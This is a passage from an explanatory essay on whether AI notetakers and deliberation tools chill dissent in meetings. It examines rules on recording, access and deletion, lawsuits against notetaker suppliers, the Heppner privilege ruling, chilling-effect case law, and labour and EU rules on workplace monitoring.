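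This criticism applies more to the Habermas Machine than to Polis. The machine searches for statements that members will endorse, so it may rank a draft that states an objection bluntly below one that mentions it gently. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they have not settled. That is possible, but readers cannot use endorsement scores to tell such a statement from one that is agreeable because it is vague. Publishing the members' original opinions beside the statement would let readers check, but it would remove some of the privacy that helped members to be frank.

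Conflict can also disappear when someone interprets the results. In 2025 Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, asked more than 2,400 Americans from every congressional district about freedom and equality. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that participants answered in their own words and then voted on propositions that AI had drawn from the answers. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that the institute later published 27 shared ideals, and that its founder, Scott Rasmussen, concluded that the United States is "a 10-10-80 nation" rather than one split evenly in two. A list of ideals that most people share is weak evidence for this, because people who all value freedom can still disagree bitterly about what the government should do. The propositions that divided participants most would be a better test.

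## Rules on recording, access and retention, and whether they protect dissent

A group that wants a useful record without silencing dissenters can choose whether to record, who may read the record and how long to keep it. The evidence in the table is indirect, and some of it is about attitudes or decisions rather than dissent.

| Rule | What it does for a dissenter | What it costs | Nearest evidence |
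|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | Leaves nothing to search or replay | Nobody can prove who said what | Fehrler and Hughes's secret committees made slightly fewer mistakes than open ones |
| Recording off for part of a meeting | Protects topics that people expect to be sensitive | The record omits what outsiders may most need | Advice from practitioners, with no measurements |
| Unattributed notes | Makes it harder to punish one person | Speakers escape blame and lose credit | Only 1 of 17 quiet students sent an anonymous comment through an AI agent |
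| Delayed release | Gives readers less power over the speaker | Errors come to light late | Fed members asked fewer questions despite a five-year delay |
| Deletion after a fixed time | Prevents later searches | Correct warnings disappear too | Court cases about whether deletion works, not about speech |
| Access for members only | Shuts out absent bosses | Outsiders cannot check the decision | Karpa's promise of confidentiality had no measurable effect |
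| Consent from everyone | Lets one person stop the recorder | So can someone with misconduct to hide | A Toronto patient agreed to a scribe, then wanted it off |
| Members' control of the system | Lets the people at risk set the terms | A majority can erase a minority's objection | Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes to monitoring, but did not measure dissent |

### Meetings without a recorder

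Legal risk has led some companies to stop recording meetings. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cites a New York Times report that corporate lawyers are removing AI notetakers before meetings start because transcripts can become evidence in lawsuits and investigations. It also cites the law firm Fisher Phillips, which says that employees' lawyers now routinely ask for recordings, transcripts and summaries.

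These corporate lawyers are protecting the company, not dissenters. If the fraud filter failed and customers sued, the engineer's warning that the team could not undo the release would be the sentence the company least wanted on a transcript. A ban on recording might make the engineer more willing to give the warning, but customers would then find it harder to show that the manager heard it.

A ban on recording can protect people with power, as a lawsuit described in Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) shows. In February 2025 an engineering company dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, on a video call. The notetaker, Fireflies.ai, kept recording after she left and later sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her claim is unproven, but without the recording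 she might never have learned of the remark.

Groups can also switch the recorder off for part of a meeting. ABC News suggests leaving delicate topics until the end and turning the notetaker off then. This works better for a planned discussion of salaries than for dissent, because people often don't know in advance that they will object. On Thursday the engineer would have had to ask for the recorder to be turned off, and everyone would have known that an objection was coming. A team could avoid this by ending every meeting with ten unrecorded minutes, as long as someone checks that the software has stopped.

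### Names, delays and limits on access

The Chatham House Rule, devised in 1927 by the London policy institute of that name, allows people to use what they hear at a meeting but not to reveal who said it or who else attended. An AI notetaker breaks the rule if it sends outsiders a transcript with speaker labels. Removing the labels is not enough if the audio is kept, since listeners may recognise a voice. The rule should protect people better at a conference of 60 than in a team of seven, because more speakers could have made the same point.

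A delay could protect the engineer from the manager's boss, but not from the manager, who heard the objection live. Hansen and colleagues studied only one length of delay at the Fed, so their results cannot show how long a delay must be to restore candour.

Limiting access to members has the same weakness when the manager is a member, but it still prevents a remark from reaching senior staff who did not hear the explanation that came with it. Members also have to believe the limit is real, which may be difficult if administrators can change the settings.

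### Why a promise of deletion may fail

If the company deleted its transcripts after 30 days, nobody could search them a year later to find out which staff object most often, but the boss could still read the notes on Monday. The engineer would also lose proof that they had given a warning, unless they had kept their own record.

Copies may also survive, because some notetakers automatically email their notes to everyone, and any recipient can forward them. If each of the seven people has an independent 3% chance of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one copy survives is 19%. Deleting a file also doesn't remove what a supplier's model has already learned from it.

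A lawsuit can stop a company from deleting records. In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The payments company would probably have to keep Thursday's transcript too if the fraud filter caused large losses, which is when the objection would matter most.

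People can also misjudge how private an AI system is. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to prepare reports on defence strategy, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents with a search warrant seized about 31 documents containing his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, decided in February 2026 that legal privilege did not stop prosecutors from reading them. ABC News incorrectly describes the ruling as an order to give prosecutors the documents.

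One reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. Another was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train Claude on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. By the same reasoning, the terms set by a notetaker's supplier could matter more than what people in a meeting believed about their privacy.

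The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI does not automatically waive privilege, and Rakoff accepted that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* cites another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court protected work done with AI. The Thursday meeting had no lawyer, so there was no such privilege to lose. Lawyers in a lawsuit could ask for its transcript whether or not AI had made it.

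### Consent and the lawsuits against notetakers

If everyone must consent to a recording, the most nervous person can block it. But refusing is itself a kind of dissent, and someone afraid to question a release may be just as afraid to question the manager's notetaker. A secret ballot before the meeting would make refusing easier. Refusing is simpler in meetings with clients. Amy Dufrane, who runs a human resources certification body, told the Associated Press that employees can say company policy forbids recording, so that they don't have to be the "bad guy".

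US laws differ on who must consent to a recording. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one participant consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Several current lawsuits concern how these rules apply to AI.

The lawsuit that has advanced furthest is against Otter.ai, whose notetaker allegedly recorded people without their consent and used their conversations to train its models. Otter replied that it was only providing a service to the account holder. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and privacy claims proceed in August 2026. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The plaintiffs had alleged enough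 to argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Clifford Chance writes that the court found Otter to be one, which is less accurate because nobody has yet proved what Otter did.

Lee also held that plaintiffs who say a conversation was confidential must give some detail of what it was about. People who sue because a notetaker recorded something sensitive may therefore have to reveal part of it in court.

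Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe three more cases:

- *Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a notetaker that captures sound from the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the call. The plaintiff says that Granola markets this as an advantage and leaves users to decide whether to notify anyone. On some plans Granola allegedly trains its models on anonymised meetings by default, and other people on the call have no account through which to opt out.
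- *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* concerns a phone call to a restaurant that an AI agent answered. The caller heard that the restaurant would record the call, but says the notice did not reveal that an AI company would receive the recording and use it.
- In *Thele v. Google*, a judge dismissed a complaint about AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet in July 2026. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI had actually accessed, and they could turn the features off. They have since filed a new version.

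If the plaintiffs win, suppliers may have to ask everyone before recording and may stop training models on the recordings. That would help people who worry about strangers or about what a model learns from them, but a manager could still read a transcript that the whole team had reluctantly agreed to.

### How courts treat claims of chilled speech

The free speech clause of the US Constitution restrains governments, so the engineer could not use it against a private employer. But cases brought under it show how much proof of a chilling effect judges have demanded. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the US Army's surveillance of lawful political groups during the Vietnam War, saying it deterred them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they alleged only a "subjective 'chill'" and no specific present or threatened harm.

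The Court applied the same rule in *Clapper*. The plaintiffs included lawyers who avoided discussing confidential matters electronically, but because the surveillance was secret, they could not show that they had been monitored. Eddington (2026), in *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, objects that the government benefits from its own secrecy. When the US government's civil liberties board asked officials whether they had assessed the programme's chilling effects, they said they had "no reliable way to do so". Eddington argues that researchers have now proved the effect, though two of the main studies cited, of Wikipedia and Google, measured reading rather than speech.

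In other cases the Court has asked for much less proof, and *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) criticises this inconsistency. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Court struck down a state law that made teachers list every group they belonged to. It reasoned that even if the state never published the lists, a teacher would feel constant pressure to avoid ties that might displease "those who control his professional destiny". The Court inferred this pressure without measuring it. An employee whose boss can read a transcript is in a similar position.

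The Court reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded information about donors to a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. All nine justices agreed that the demand harmed the group by deterring donors, even before any court had enforced it. They distinguished *Laird* because the attorney general had targeted this group for investigation. McDonnell, whose organisation filed a brief supporting the centres, reports that the Court also rejected the argument that a later promise to keep the names private had cured the harm (*First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The justices decided only that the group could sue, not that the demand was unlawful (King & Spalding, *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

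Three US unions have since cited *First Choice* in their own lawsuit, which alleges that the government uses AI to search noncitizens' online posts for views it dislikes. In October, *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) reported that the case could continue. Femia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions.

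By contrast, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), in a case about a national census, recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who may learn and use their personal data. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest and under a clear law. The court reasoned that people who don't know what others have recorded about them may avoid unusual behaviour, and that people who expect the state to register their attendance at a meeting may stay away. It considered this harmful to democracy as well as to the individual.

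The German judges had no better measurements of chilling than the American ones, but they placed the burden of uncertainty on the state. In *Laird*, the people under surveillance lost because they could not show a specific harm. The German court let the state conduct most of its census but struck down plans to share the data with other authorities and required rules for deleting identifying details. According to Thomas Helbing's *German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), judgment of 15 December 1983*, the decision still shapes German data protection law.

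### Juries, union organising and bargaining

Jurors have unusually strong protection against being recorded. In 1954, researchers from the University of Chicago secretly recorded juries in Wichita, Kansas, with the judges' permission. After a public outcry, Congress made it a crime in 1956 to record a federal jury's deliberations. The law may make it easier for a lone juror to hold out, but it also prevents researchers from recording federal juries to test this.

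With narrow exceptions, federal courts also bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations when a verdict is challenged. This rule can protect prejudice as well as honest disagreement, so in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) the Supreme Court added an exception for cases in which a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict. Secrecy is safer for juries than for most groups, because trials are normally public and jurors seldom deliberate alongside their boss. Customers of the payments company, by contrast, have no public hearing where they could learn about the risks of its fraud filter.

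US labour law bars employers from spying on union organising or giving workers the impression that they are doing so. It also protects employees without a union who act together over pay or conditions. The engineer's doubts about the release would probably not be protected, but a shared complaint about being on call over the holiday might be. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) proposed treating much intrusive electronic monitoring as unlawful, but an acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

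The NLRB has also restricted recording in negotiations between employers and unions. As Lippes Mathias' *Trust Issues* explains, the board ruled in *Bartlett-Collins* that neither side may hold up a deal by insisting on a court reporter. In a June 2025 memo described by the NLRB (2025), the acting general counsel, William Cowen, argued that secretly recording these talks is always unlawful because it destroys the trust they need. Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Acting GC* (2025) reports that Cowen also cited the spread of AI and personal recording devices as a reason. The memo guides the agency's prosecutors, but Proskauer's *NLRB Acting GC* (2025) notes that it is not binding law.

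### Works councils and the EU's ban on emotion recognition

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A council could insist, for example, that an AI notetaker leave out speakers' names or that managers never use transcripts in appraisals. The council negotiates for everyone, so no employee has to refuse the notetaker alone.

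French employers with at least 50 staff must inform and consult an elected committee before they introduce monitoring, but they can go ahead even if the committee objects. Courts can still enforce the duty to consult. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had started using them before the consultation ended.

These powers may do more to make monitoring acceptable than to make dissent safer, since Belloc and colleagues found more monitoring in workplaces with employee representatives. A council dominated by one department could also agree to rules that leave another department's staff unprotected.

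Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. In the EU, the manager therefore may not use a notetaker to detect anger in the engineer's voice. But the ban does not cover software that analyses only the words, so an employer could still run a model like Tsang and Yang's on old transcripts to find hidden dissent, as long as the employer complied with data protection law and, in Germany, had the works council's agreement.
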